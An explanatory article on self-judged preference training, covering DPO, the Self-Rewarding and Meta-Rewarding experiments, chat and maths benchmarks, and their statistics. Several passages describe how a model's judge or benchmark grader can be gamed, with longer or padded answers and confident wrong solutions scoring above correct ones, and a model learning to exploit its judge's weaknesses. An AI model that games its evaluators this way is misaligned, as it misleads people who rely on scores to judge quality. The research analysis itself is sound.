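# Self-Judged Preference Data in Mathematics, Code and Chat

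## How a model's own scores become training data, and what the benchmarks measure

Self-judged preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt that a language model has both written and ranked. Further training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones it ranked higher. Developers usually get preference judgments from paid people or from a stronger model, but a model that scores its own answers needs neither. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that human judgment would eventually become a bottleneck, since a model cannot learn much from labellers weaker than itself. Over several rounds of training, their model won far more comparisons on a chat benchmark but improved little at mathematics. Understanding that gap requires knowing how the training works and how each kind of benchmark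 scores an answer.

### Pairs and judges

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. To build one, the model answers the same prompt several times. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A judge then scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. If all the scores are equal, there is no pair.

The judge is a language model prompted with the user's question, the answer and some criteria. The prompt usually asks for a short justification followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three versions, in which the judge compares two answers, scores one answer alone, or grades an answer against a reference solution. Yuan and colleagues had their model score single answers out of five.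 Self-judging normally has no reference solution, which is a serious loss in mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. In one case GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but went wrong after reading the faulty answers. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are only a demonstration, but they show that a model that can solve a problem may still misgrade answers to it.

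A preference pair also records only which answer ranked higher. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the pair may carry information about tone or layout, but not about correctness.

### Direct preference optimization

In the older way to train on preferences, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it gets a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning.

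Their argument starts from a known result. For any reward r, and a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward in terms of the model. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences needs only the difference, since it sets the probability that one answer beats another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The result is a loss that one can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

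$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected})\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here h(y) is the log-ratio of p(y) to p₀(y) for an answer y. For a given prompt, p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and p₀(y) is the probability under a frozen reference model. The reference is normally a copy of the model from before this round of training.

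Suppose that partway through training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, meaning it is about seven times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, meaning it is about a twentieth as likely. The difference is 5, and multiplying by β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47.

Training then lowers the loss by raising the probability of the chosen answer and reducing that of the rejected one. The size of this change depends on a weight, which Rafailov and colleagues derived as σ(rejected reward − chosen reward). In the example, the weight is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. Now suppose the judge had mistakenly swapped the labels, with everything else unchanged.

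| | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| β × (chosen − rejected log-ratio) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| σ of that value | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Gradient weight | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Answer that becomes more likely | the better one | the worse one |

The mislabelled pair pushes the model in the wrong direction about 1.6 times as hard as the correct pair pushes it in the right one. The weighting is meant to concentrate training on pairs that the model does not yet order correctly, but in the formula a wrong label is indistinguishable from a correct label that the model has not yet learned. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a more noise-resistant form of preference training, makes the same point about DPO.

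The amount of harm depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. At the start of a round the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the judge mislabels 20% of otherwise similar pairs at random, those pairs cancel an equal number of good ones, and 60% of the useful push remains. As the model learns, the weight shifts towards the bad pairs until the good and bad pairs balance. In the example above, they would balance if 38% of the labels were wrong. Random errors therefore slow learning and limit how far it goes, but they do not reverse it as long as most labels are right. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, a 2026 paper, notes that performance falls as the noise rate rises and lists several repairs, one of which softens every label according to the noise rate.

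Systematic errors in a judge's scores do more harm than random ones because they don't cancel out. If a judge regularly scores confident wrong solutions above hesitant right ones, training on more data reinforces the mistake. Self-judges are probably especially prone to this on tasks with checkable answers, because the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it.

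### Chat benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions like those people give a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A grader, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions, and a model as good as the baseline would get 50%.

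Length has a large effect on the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the baseline model's instructions, and its win rate rose from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. They corrected for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the grader's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rate. After the correction, the same two instructions moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction raised the score of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2%, so one paper's raw win rate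 is not comparable with another's length-controlled one. Some later experimenters also control for length when choosing the training pairs.

Style features other than length also affect benchmark scores. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts from Chatbot Arena users. The grader compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, in both orders, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. When Li and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, bold type and lists, the detailed version scored slightly below the ordinary one, 39.8 against 41.7, which suggests that unadjusted Arena-Hard scores partly measure presentation.

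MT-Bench, the oldest of these tests, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that include maths and coding. GPT-4 usually marks the answers out of ten. Small changes in an MT-Bench score mean very little. Among twenty well-known models, Li and colleagues could confidently separate only 22.6% of the possible pairs with MT-Bench, compared with 87.4% with Arena-Hard and 83.2% with length-controlled AlpacaEval.

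All three benchmarks pose a further problem for self-judged training because their grader, like the judge in training, is a language model. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. If the self-judge and the grader share such a weakness, training can raise the win rate without improving the content of the answers. This is not a reason to dismiss every gain, because the benchmark rankings closely follow human votes, and people value answers that are complete and easy to read.

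### Benchmarks with checkable answers

GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), contains about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems written by people. Each takes between two and eight steps to solve, and 1,319 of them form the test set. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), is harder. Its 12,500 problems come from high-school competitions and cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. For both benchmarks, a program compares the final answer with the known one. HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), contains 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

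GSM8K scores only the final number, so a model gets no credit for learning to explain its working clearly and, as Cobbe and colleagues pointed out, loses nothing for reaching the right number by bad reasoning. Similarly, a program can pass eight tests and fail on a ninth input. A model's solutions can therefore become better written while its GSM8K score stays flat. Within the limits of the measurement, a flat score does rule out a large rise in the share of problems solved.

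A benchmark's questions are a sample of those that could have been asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for right-or-wrong questions is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. For a score near 50%, the standard error on GSM8K is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 2.7 points either way. At the same score, the standard error is about 0.7 points on MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, and nearly 4 points on HumanEval.

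The difference between two models' scores carries the error of both, so if a paper gives only total scores, a difference of less than about 4 points on GSM8K could be chance. Miller advises comparing the models question by question, which narrows the interval because two models tend to get the same questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the 4 points shrink to 2.7, and successive versions of one model may well correlate more strongly than that. These intervals don't include variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed could produce a different score, and only repeating the run would show how different. A one-point gain on GSM8K may therefore not be a real change, but on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard error is at most 1.8 points, a ten-point gain in win rate certainly is, whatever the reason.

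These older tests no longer reveal much about the strongest models of 2026. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reported that leading models already scored about 95% on GSM8K and that some developers had stopped publishing a score. Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark, since Vendrow and colleagues had to discard 26 badly posed questions from a sample of 300. Bad questions matter less in a before-and-after comparison, where both versions of the model face the same ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used HumanEval as their opening example of a saturated benchmark and found that 29 of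 60 benchmarks had largely stopped distinguishing the top models. The mathematics pages of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* follow newer tests, FrontierMath and MathArena.

Most experiments on self-judged training used much weaker models than today's. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places old and new models on a single scale of mathematical ability. The chat version of Llama 2 70B, from the model family Yuan and colleagues used, scores −3.18 and Llama 3 70B scores −1.91, while Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from early 2026, scores above +1.5. The older models had plenty of room to improve on GSM8K and MATH, so a ceiling in the test cannot explain a flat score. But they were also weak at mathematics, and a model that knows more mathematics may judge its own solutions better.

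## Self-Rewarding Language Models and the flat mathematics score

In January 2024 Yuan and colleagues published an experiment on Llama 2 70B, starting from the version that had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained three models in sequence: M1 on a small set of examples from human conversations, M2 on pairs of responses that M1 had judged, and M3 on pairs that M2 had judged. From M1 to M3, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.27% to 57.70%.

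### How the loop worked

Yuan and colleagues started with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. They picked 3,200 English prompts with top-ranked human answers and trained Llama 2 on these alone to get a baseline model.

The experimenters also wanted examples of judging, so they used Open Assistant, which often has several ranked human answers to one prompt. The baseline model wrote a short justification and a score out of five for each answer, and they kept its output only where the scores agreed with the human ranking. Too many of the scores were 4, so they discarded some of those. That left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing. M1 is Llama 2 trained to reproduce both the 3,200 answers and the 1,630 judgments.

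M1 therefore had some human help in learning to judge. People's rankings decided which justifications it learned from, although people did not write the justifications. A version trained without this help, on only the 3,200 answers, often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were usually 4. Since equal scores yield no pair, that version produced only 541 pairs in its first round and 429 in its second.

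With M1 in place, a round of self-judged training went as follows.

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's own chat version of the model, wrote new prompts. Each time it saw eight sample prompts to imitate, six from the Open Assistant data and two that a model had generated. This prompt writer stayed the same throughout.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 scored each answer three times, and the experimenters took the average.
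4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO training on the pairs, starting from M1, produced M2.

The first round yielded 3,964 pairs. M2 then took over the answering and scoring, and its 6,942 pairs produced M3.

The losing answers mattered. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding 11,254 answers with a perfect self-awarded score to the supervised training data, without any losing answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

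The experimenters also used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the current model's answers to 253 general prompts with those from the previous checkpoint. This check favoured versions that wrote better chat answers. The procedure never checked mathematical answers for correctness, so a model could have become less accurate at mathematics without anyone noticing until the final tests.

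### A rubric with no point for correctness

The judge's prompt awards one point for each of five criteria: relevance, how much of the question the answer addresses, usefulness, clarity and organisation, and expert quality. None of these criteria mentions whether the answer is correct.

An invented word problem shows how this can go wrong. A coach leaves the depot with 48 passengers. At the first stop, a quarter of them get off and 6 more get on. At the second stop, a third of the passengers on board get off. How many are left? The coach has 42 passengers after the first stop, so 14 get off at the second and 28 remain.

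Suppose one answer consists only of the line "48 − 12 + 6 = 42, 42 − 14 = 28". Another restates the question, explains each stop under its own heading and finishes with a clear conclusion. At the second stop, however, it takes a third of the original 48 passengers instead of the 42 on board, and concludes that 26 people are left. A judge that misses the slip might score them like this:

| One point for | Terse answer: 28 (right) | Full answer: 26 (wrong) |
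|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | 1 | 1 |
| Addressing a substantial part of the question | 1 | 1 |
| Answering its basic elements in a useful way | 1 | 1 |
| A clear, comprehensive, well-organised answer in an assistant's voice | 0 | 1 |
| An expert, engaging answer tailored to the user | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

The wrong answer scores higher, and DPO then makes it more likely. If the judge spots the mistake and withholds only the point for usefulness, both answers score 3 and the pair is dropped. The right answer scores higher only if the judge spots the mistake and deducts at least two points for it. The rubric doesn't require that deduction, but it allows it, because a wrong total is not very useful and does not reflect expert knowledge.

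Scoring each answer three times helps if the judge spots the mistake on most attempts. Suppose the judge deducts two points when it spots the mistake. If it does so once in three attempts, the wrong answer averages 3.33 and still beats the terse right answer. If it does so twice, the wrong answer averages 2.67 and the right answer wins. Averaging makes no difference if the judge shares the misunderstanding behind the wrong answer, because it will miss the mistake every time.

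The wording of the judge's prompt had a large effect even on chat answers. Yuan and colleagues first tried an older prompt that asks the judge to place an answer in one of five quality bands. The baseline model agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs with this prompt and 65.1% with the additive rubric. Guessing would give about 50%, so ties presumably counted as disagreements.

### The chat results

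| | Llama 2 70B | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | – | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: maths, coding, reasoning | – | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other five categories | – | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 56.80% | 50.72% | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
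| Judge's agreement with human rankings | – | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The gain on AlpacaEval is far too large to be chance, and other comparisons also show improvement. On a separate set of 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 to M2 in 11.7%. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. The remaining cases were ties, including those where GPT-4's preference changed with the order of the answers.

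It is less clear what the gain consists of. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and the win rates predate AlpacaEval's correction for length. M3 scored above the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but the correction later nearly doubled GPT-4's score. Because M3's answers were so long, it would probably have gained much less, if anything, so its apparent lead over GPT-4 may well be an effect of length.

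Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might be a factor. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the later models did progressively better against the baseline. This is some evidence that people prefer M3's answers too, although people can also favour longer answers.

When GPT-4 sorted AlpacaEval's 805 instructions by topic, only 52 fell under mathematics and logical reasoning and 44 under software. The win rate rose in most categories, but mathematics and logic showed little or no improvement. With 52 prompts, a win rate between 10% and 20% has a standard error of roughly four to six points, so the result for mathematics and logic is weak evidence on its own. It does show that a model could double its overall win rate without improving on these questions, which make up 6.5% of the total.

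### Whether the GSM8K fall is real

On the 1,319 test questions, M1 got 795 right, M2 got 782 and M3 got 761. The fall from M1 to M3 is 34 questions, or 2.57 percentage points. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two separately reported scores as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

The two standard errors are 1.35 and 1.36 points, which combine to a standard error of 1.91 for the change. The fall is 1.34 times that, well short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 1.2.

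This test is too cautious. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive but needs the individual results, though its standard error can be estimated without them. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of a single model's score. If that holds here, the paired standard error is about 1.35 points and the fall is 1.9 standard errors, just under the conventional threshold for significance.

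The 34-question fall from M1 to M3 would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the two models had different results on fewer than about 300 of the 1,319 questions. Two versions of the same model could plausibly differ on more or fewer than that.

Results on other benchmarks make it more likely that the mathematics score really did fall slightly. Yuan and colleagues ran nine standard tests, and on seven of them, including GSM8K, the score fell in both rounds. From M1 to M3, ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by 5.8 points, and Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, fell by 3.6. MMLU, a broad exam, stayed level, and OpenBookQA, another science test, rose by 0.8. Several of these tests only check which of the supplied options the model assigns the highest probability, so they are weak evidence about the answers it would write. Even so, the general decline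 is hard to explain by an unlucky sample of arithmetic problems.

Yuan and colleagues described performance on these tests as mostly maintained, and compared the drops to the "alignment tax" that OpenAI had reported when it trained GPT-3 on human preferences. Their description seems fair for GSM8K, where the score was flat or slightly down. Even the widest interval allows a rise of just over one point, over two rounds in which the chat win rate doubled.

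### Three ways to read the MT-Bench gains

Yuan and colleagues reported smaller MT-Bench gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning than in the other categories, though whether that is right depends on the measure used.

| Change from M1 to M3 | Maths, coding, reasoning | Other five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gain as a share of the starting score | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Gain as a share of the room left below 10 | 5.5% | 38% |

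The technical categories gained fewer points than the other categories but more in proportion, because their starting score was less than half as high. The difference is largest in the last row, which shows how much of the gap to full marks training closed. Training closed more than a third of the gap in the other categories, where M1 was already close to full marks, and about a twentieth of the much larger gap in the technical categories. This measure suits the question best because it shows how much of the remaining error training corrected, though it assumes that the last marks are no harder to earn than the first.

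The contrast looks less certain in the individual category scores. Mathematics rose from 3.05 to 3.50 and reasoning from 4.35 to 4.80, about the same gain in points as writing, which rose from 9.10 to 9.58. Coding rose only slightly, from 4.10 to 4.20. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from role-play, which gained more than a point.

Each category's score is also based on only twenty graded answers. The mathematics total rose from 61 marks to 70, and a single answer improving from 1 to 10 would account for the whole gain. M3's reasoning score was also still lower than the baseline's 5.30. MT-Bench therefore can't settle whether self-judged training helped a little with mathematics or not at all. The gap between categories is a more dependable finding, as all four models scored around 4 in the technical categories and around 9 in the others.

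### The jump before any self-judging

The largest change on GSM8K came before the model had judged any of its own answers for training. The score rose from 50.72% for the baseline to 60.27% for M1, a difference of 126 questions, or about five standard errors even by the cautious test. M1's only extra training data were 1,630 examples of judging chat answers. Yuan and colleagues did not explain the jump.

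Part of the explanation may be that chat training had damaged the baseline, which scored six points below raw Llama 2, while M1 scored 3.5 points above raw Llama 2. However, the raw model's scores probably come from Meta's own report on Llama 2. All nine of its benchmark scores end in a zero, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,319 comes to its mathematics score of 56.80%. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's report gives 56.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt. If the test set-up was different, gaps of a few points from raw Llama 2 mean little, but the comparison between the baseline and M1 is unaffected.

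Learning to judge could have improved the model's reasoning. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) found a similar pattern with 50,000 problems, about two thirds of them mathematical. DeepSeekMath 7B started at 64.3% on GSM8K. Training it to imitate error-filled solutions lowered its score to 34.7%, while training it to write critiques of the same solutions raised it to 74.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4% at the start, 59.5% after imitation training and 88.8% after critique training. But GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the critiques used for training, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-4o's knowledge of mathematics.

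Training a model to judge solutions can improve its problem solving, even without a stronger teacher. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own mathematical solutions were right, checking each verdict against gold labels. On average over six benchmarks, the models then solved problems about as well as models trained directly on solving them. The smallest reached 21.7%, against 20.2% for direct training, and the largest 38.4%, against 38.9%. The 2024 paper *Critic-CoT* found a smaller effect on a stronger model, whose GSM8K accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.7% with critique training.

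All of these experiments used mathematical problems and involved far more training than 1,630 judgments of chat answers. So little indirect training was unlikely to make Llama 2 much better at arithmetic.

The format of the answers may be a simpler explanation. Each judging example is a few sentences of reasoning followed by a number in a fixed form. A GSM8K answer needs the same structure, because a program searches for the final number and marks the answer wrong if it can't find it. Training on 3,200 conversational answers may have made the model less likely to work through a problem and end on a number, and the judging examples may have reversed this.

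The MT-Bench scores fit this account. GPT-4 grades those answers regardless of layout, and the mathematics score rose only from 3.00 to 3.05 between the baseline and M1, while the combined score for the three technical categories fell slightly. This is weak evidence, because a real improvement could easily fail to show up in ten questions. Checking by hand the baseline's GSM8K answers that were marked wrong would show how many contained the right number in a form the program failed to detect.

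Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed. Wang compared models that differed only in their random seed. On Natural Questions, they differed more often than the sampling of questions would predict, while on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they differed less often. A second baseline might have scored a few points higher or lower than the first, although a gap of nearly ten points would be large for chance alone.

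Whatever caused the jump, M1 was already more than seven points above the baseline in mathematics. The two rounds of self-judged pairs then lowered the score, so M3's final seven-point lead over the baseline does not show that self-rewarding training helped.

### A better judge of chat answers

The judge seemed to improve over the rounds. Yuan and colleagues measured how often its scores ordered two answers the same way humans did, and this rose from 78.7% for M1 to 81.7% for M3. The judging examples had earlier produced a much larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%. If the 541 test examples provide about that many independent comparisons, the later three-point rise could be chance. The other four measures of agreement also rose from M1 to M3, which makes a real gain more likely, though all five use the same answers.

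Yuan and colleagues suggested that the model became a better judge because it was becoming better at following instructions in general, and judging is one such task. They described the possible result as "a kind of virtuous circle", in which better answers and better judging improve each other, though they expected the gains to stop eventually.

This accuracy figure is very weak evidence that the model can judge mathematics. The human rankings reflect which chat answers people preferred, and a judge can match them well by recognising clarity, completeness and tone. The test answers were written by people, whereas in training the judge had to compare four answers from the same model, which probably resembled one another more closely and contained mistakes the model tended to make. A judge could agree with 82% of the human rankings and still do no better than guessing when ranking its own solutions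 to word problems.

The virtuous circle is also doubtful where answers are checkable, because getting better at a task does not reliably make a model better at judging it. Chen and colleagues tested whether models trained to solve mathematical problems got better at judging another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest model, hardly changed for the smallest, and fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one.

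### Why the mathematics score stayed flat

Yuan and colleagues attributed the smaller technical gains to the choice of prompts. Open Assistant contains few reasoning tasks, and the prompt writer imitated it. When they plotted the seed and generated prompts by similarity, the two sets largely overlapped, so the generated prompts presumably also included few reasoning tasks. They proposed starting from a wider range of prompts in future work.

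If only a small share of the 10,906 pairs involved mathematics, there is good reason to expect little change in either direction, because even a perfect judge would have had few chances to reward correct solutions, and a poor judge few chances to do harm. The flat score therefore doesn't show what would have happened with more mathematics in the mix, when the rubric problem would have come up in every pair. Later experimenters ran the same loop on mathematics prompts, which tests the judge much more directly, and others repeated the original experiment on newer models.

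The other explanation in "Self-Rewarding Language Models" is that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. That fits the chat results well, since a model can learn to give fuller and better-organised answers without learning any new facts. It explains the mathematics score less well, because Llama 2 could do much better at mathematics with what it already knew.

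Pang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, showed this three months later. They had Llama 2-Chat 70B write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and used gold labels to pair right solutions with wrong ones. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. The model wrote nearly all the training text, and the team added one human solution per problem so that every problem had at least one correct answer. The model could already produce many correct solutions, and the gold labels identified them for training.

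By then the researchers also gave more weight to the difficulty of judging. Pang and colleagues noted that self-rewarding and similar methods had brought only moderate gains on reasoning tests, or had even lowered scores. They chose fixed problems with gold labels partly because generating new problems and scoring the answers would require a language model to verify correctness, which they described as "known to be difficult".

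Their experiment does not isolate the judge as the cause, however, because other things changed too. All the prompts were mathematical, and each round used 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the self-rewarding loop. They also changed the training loss. When they used plain DPO on their first-round pairs, with the same gold labels, accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 73.1% with the changed loss.

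The reason is probably that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A chosen answer at +2 and a rejected one at −3 give the same loss as a chosen answer at −1 and a rejected one at −6, even though in the second case the correct solution has become less likely than it was before training. Pang and colleagues saw the probability of the chosen solutions fall in this way, and added a term to the loss that rewards making them more likely. The self-rewarding loop used plain DPO, so even with mathematical prompts and a judge that made no mistakes, it might have gained only a few points on GSM8K.

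## Meta-Rewarding, which trains the judge as well as the answers

In the self-rewarding loop, the training pairs consisted only of answers. The judge changed because it was the same model that wrote the answers, but no example after the first stage showed it how to judge better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, first posted in July 2024, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that if the judge doesn't improve, it will soon stop giving useful feedback or the model will learn to exploit its weaknesses. They therefore had the model judge its own judgments and trained it on the results. Their training raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92% to 39.44%. They did not test the model on mathematics or code with checkable answers.

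### One model in three roles

Wu and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They first trained it on the judging examples from the self-rewarding experiment, which depend on human rankings. They then ran four rounds of self-judged training, each with 5,000 prompts from a pool generated by Llama 2-Chat 70B.

In each round the model wrote seven answers to every prompt and scored each answer eleven times with the same five-point rubric as before. That comes to about 385,000 judgments per round. An answer's reward was the average of its scores.

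The model's third role was meta-judge, which produced the judgment pairs as follows.

1. For each prompt, the experimenters took the answer whose eleven scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it.
2. The model read the prompt, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments, then explained which judgment applied the rubric more accurately. It compared every pair of judgments in both orders, which makes up to 110 comparisons per answer.
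3. The experimenters weighted the wins to offset any preference for one position. If the judgment shown first won 60% of the time, a win in first position counted 0.4 and a win in second position 0.6.
4. They gave each judgment an Elo score, as in chess. The difference between two Elo scores predicts how likely one judgment is to beat the other, and the fitted scores are those that best predict the weighted results.
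5. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores became the pair, unless the winning one was too long.

DPO then trained the model on both answer pairs and judgment pairs in the first two rounds, and on answer pairs alone in the last two. Wu and colleagues reported that the meta-judge's preference for one position had hindered improvement in the third round.

### Length control in choosing pairs

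The judge tends to favour long answers, so always pairing the highest score with the lowest can teach the model to write at greater length. Wu and colleagues instead treated answers with similar scores as equally good. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets the width of two bands:

$$\text{top: } s \ge (1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}, \qquad \text{bottom: } s \le (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$$

Here, s is an answer's score, and S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt. The shortest answer in the top band becomes the preferred answer, and the longest in the bottom band becomes the rejected one. With ρ = 0, the method goes back to pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. In this invented example, ρ = 0.4 means the top band starts at 4.4 and the bottom band ends at 4.2.

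| Score | Length (characters) | Band | Pair with ρ = 0 | Pair with ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2,600 | top | wins | |
| 4.6 | 2,100 | top | | |
| 4.5 | 1,700 | top | | wins |
| 4.3 | 1,500 | neither | | |
| 4.1 | 2,300 | bottom | | loses |
| 3.9 | 1,600 | bottom | | |
| 3.8 | 1,200 | bottom | loses | |

The shorter answer now wins, but the score gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.4, so the winner is less certain to be the better answer. Length control also can't correct a wrong score. In the coach problem, the full but wrong answer scored 4 and the terse but right one scored 3, so the two fall in opposite bands at any ρ below 1 and the right answer still loses.

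Length control had a modest measured effect. When Wu and colleagues ran the fourth round without a meta-judge, answers averaged 2,063 characters with length control off (ρ = 0) and 1,806 with ρ = 0.3, while the length-controlled win rate rose only from 34.68% to 35.83%. With the meta-judge, answers averaged 2,212 characters with length control off and 2,003 with ρ = 0.4. Even with it off, answers grew far less than in the original self-rewarding experiment, where they more than doubled in length. Llama 3's answers already averaged 1,899 characters at the start, so there may have been less to gain from writing more.

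### The chat results

Wu and colleagues also ran a version without the meta-judge, which amounts to self-rewarding training on the newer model.

| | AlpacaEval 2, without meta-judge | AlpacaEval 2, with meta-judge | Arena-Hard, without | Arena-Hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 22.92% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After the judging examples | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
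| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, and average answer length hardly changed, so longer answers can't explain the gain this time. Of the 16.5-point rise, 2.6 points came from the judging examples, before any self-judging. The ordinary self-rewarding rounds account for another 10 points, and the meta-judge accounts for the last 4.

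Those last 4 points are the least certain. The meta-judge's advantage was only 0.6 points after three rounds, and most of the 4 points appeared in the fourth, when neither version trained on judgment pairs. With 805 instructions, a 4-point difference between two separately reported win rates is about 1.6 standard errors. On Arena-Hard the final difference is 1.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Besides the meta-judge, the two versions also differed in ρ. The version with the meta-judge used 0.32 in rounds two and three and 0.4 in round four, while the other used 0 until the fourth round and then 0.1.

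In the first round, Wu and colleagues tried choosing answer pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of Llama 3 8B. The win rate was 24.63%, lower than the 27.85% reached when Llama 3 8B judged its own answers. They suspected that Starling favoured long answers.

### Mathematics

The win rate rose in 17 of 18 AlpacaEval categories, including science and literature. It rose only slightly in mathematics, but that category has about 50 prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

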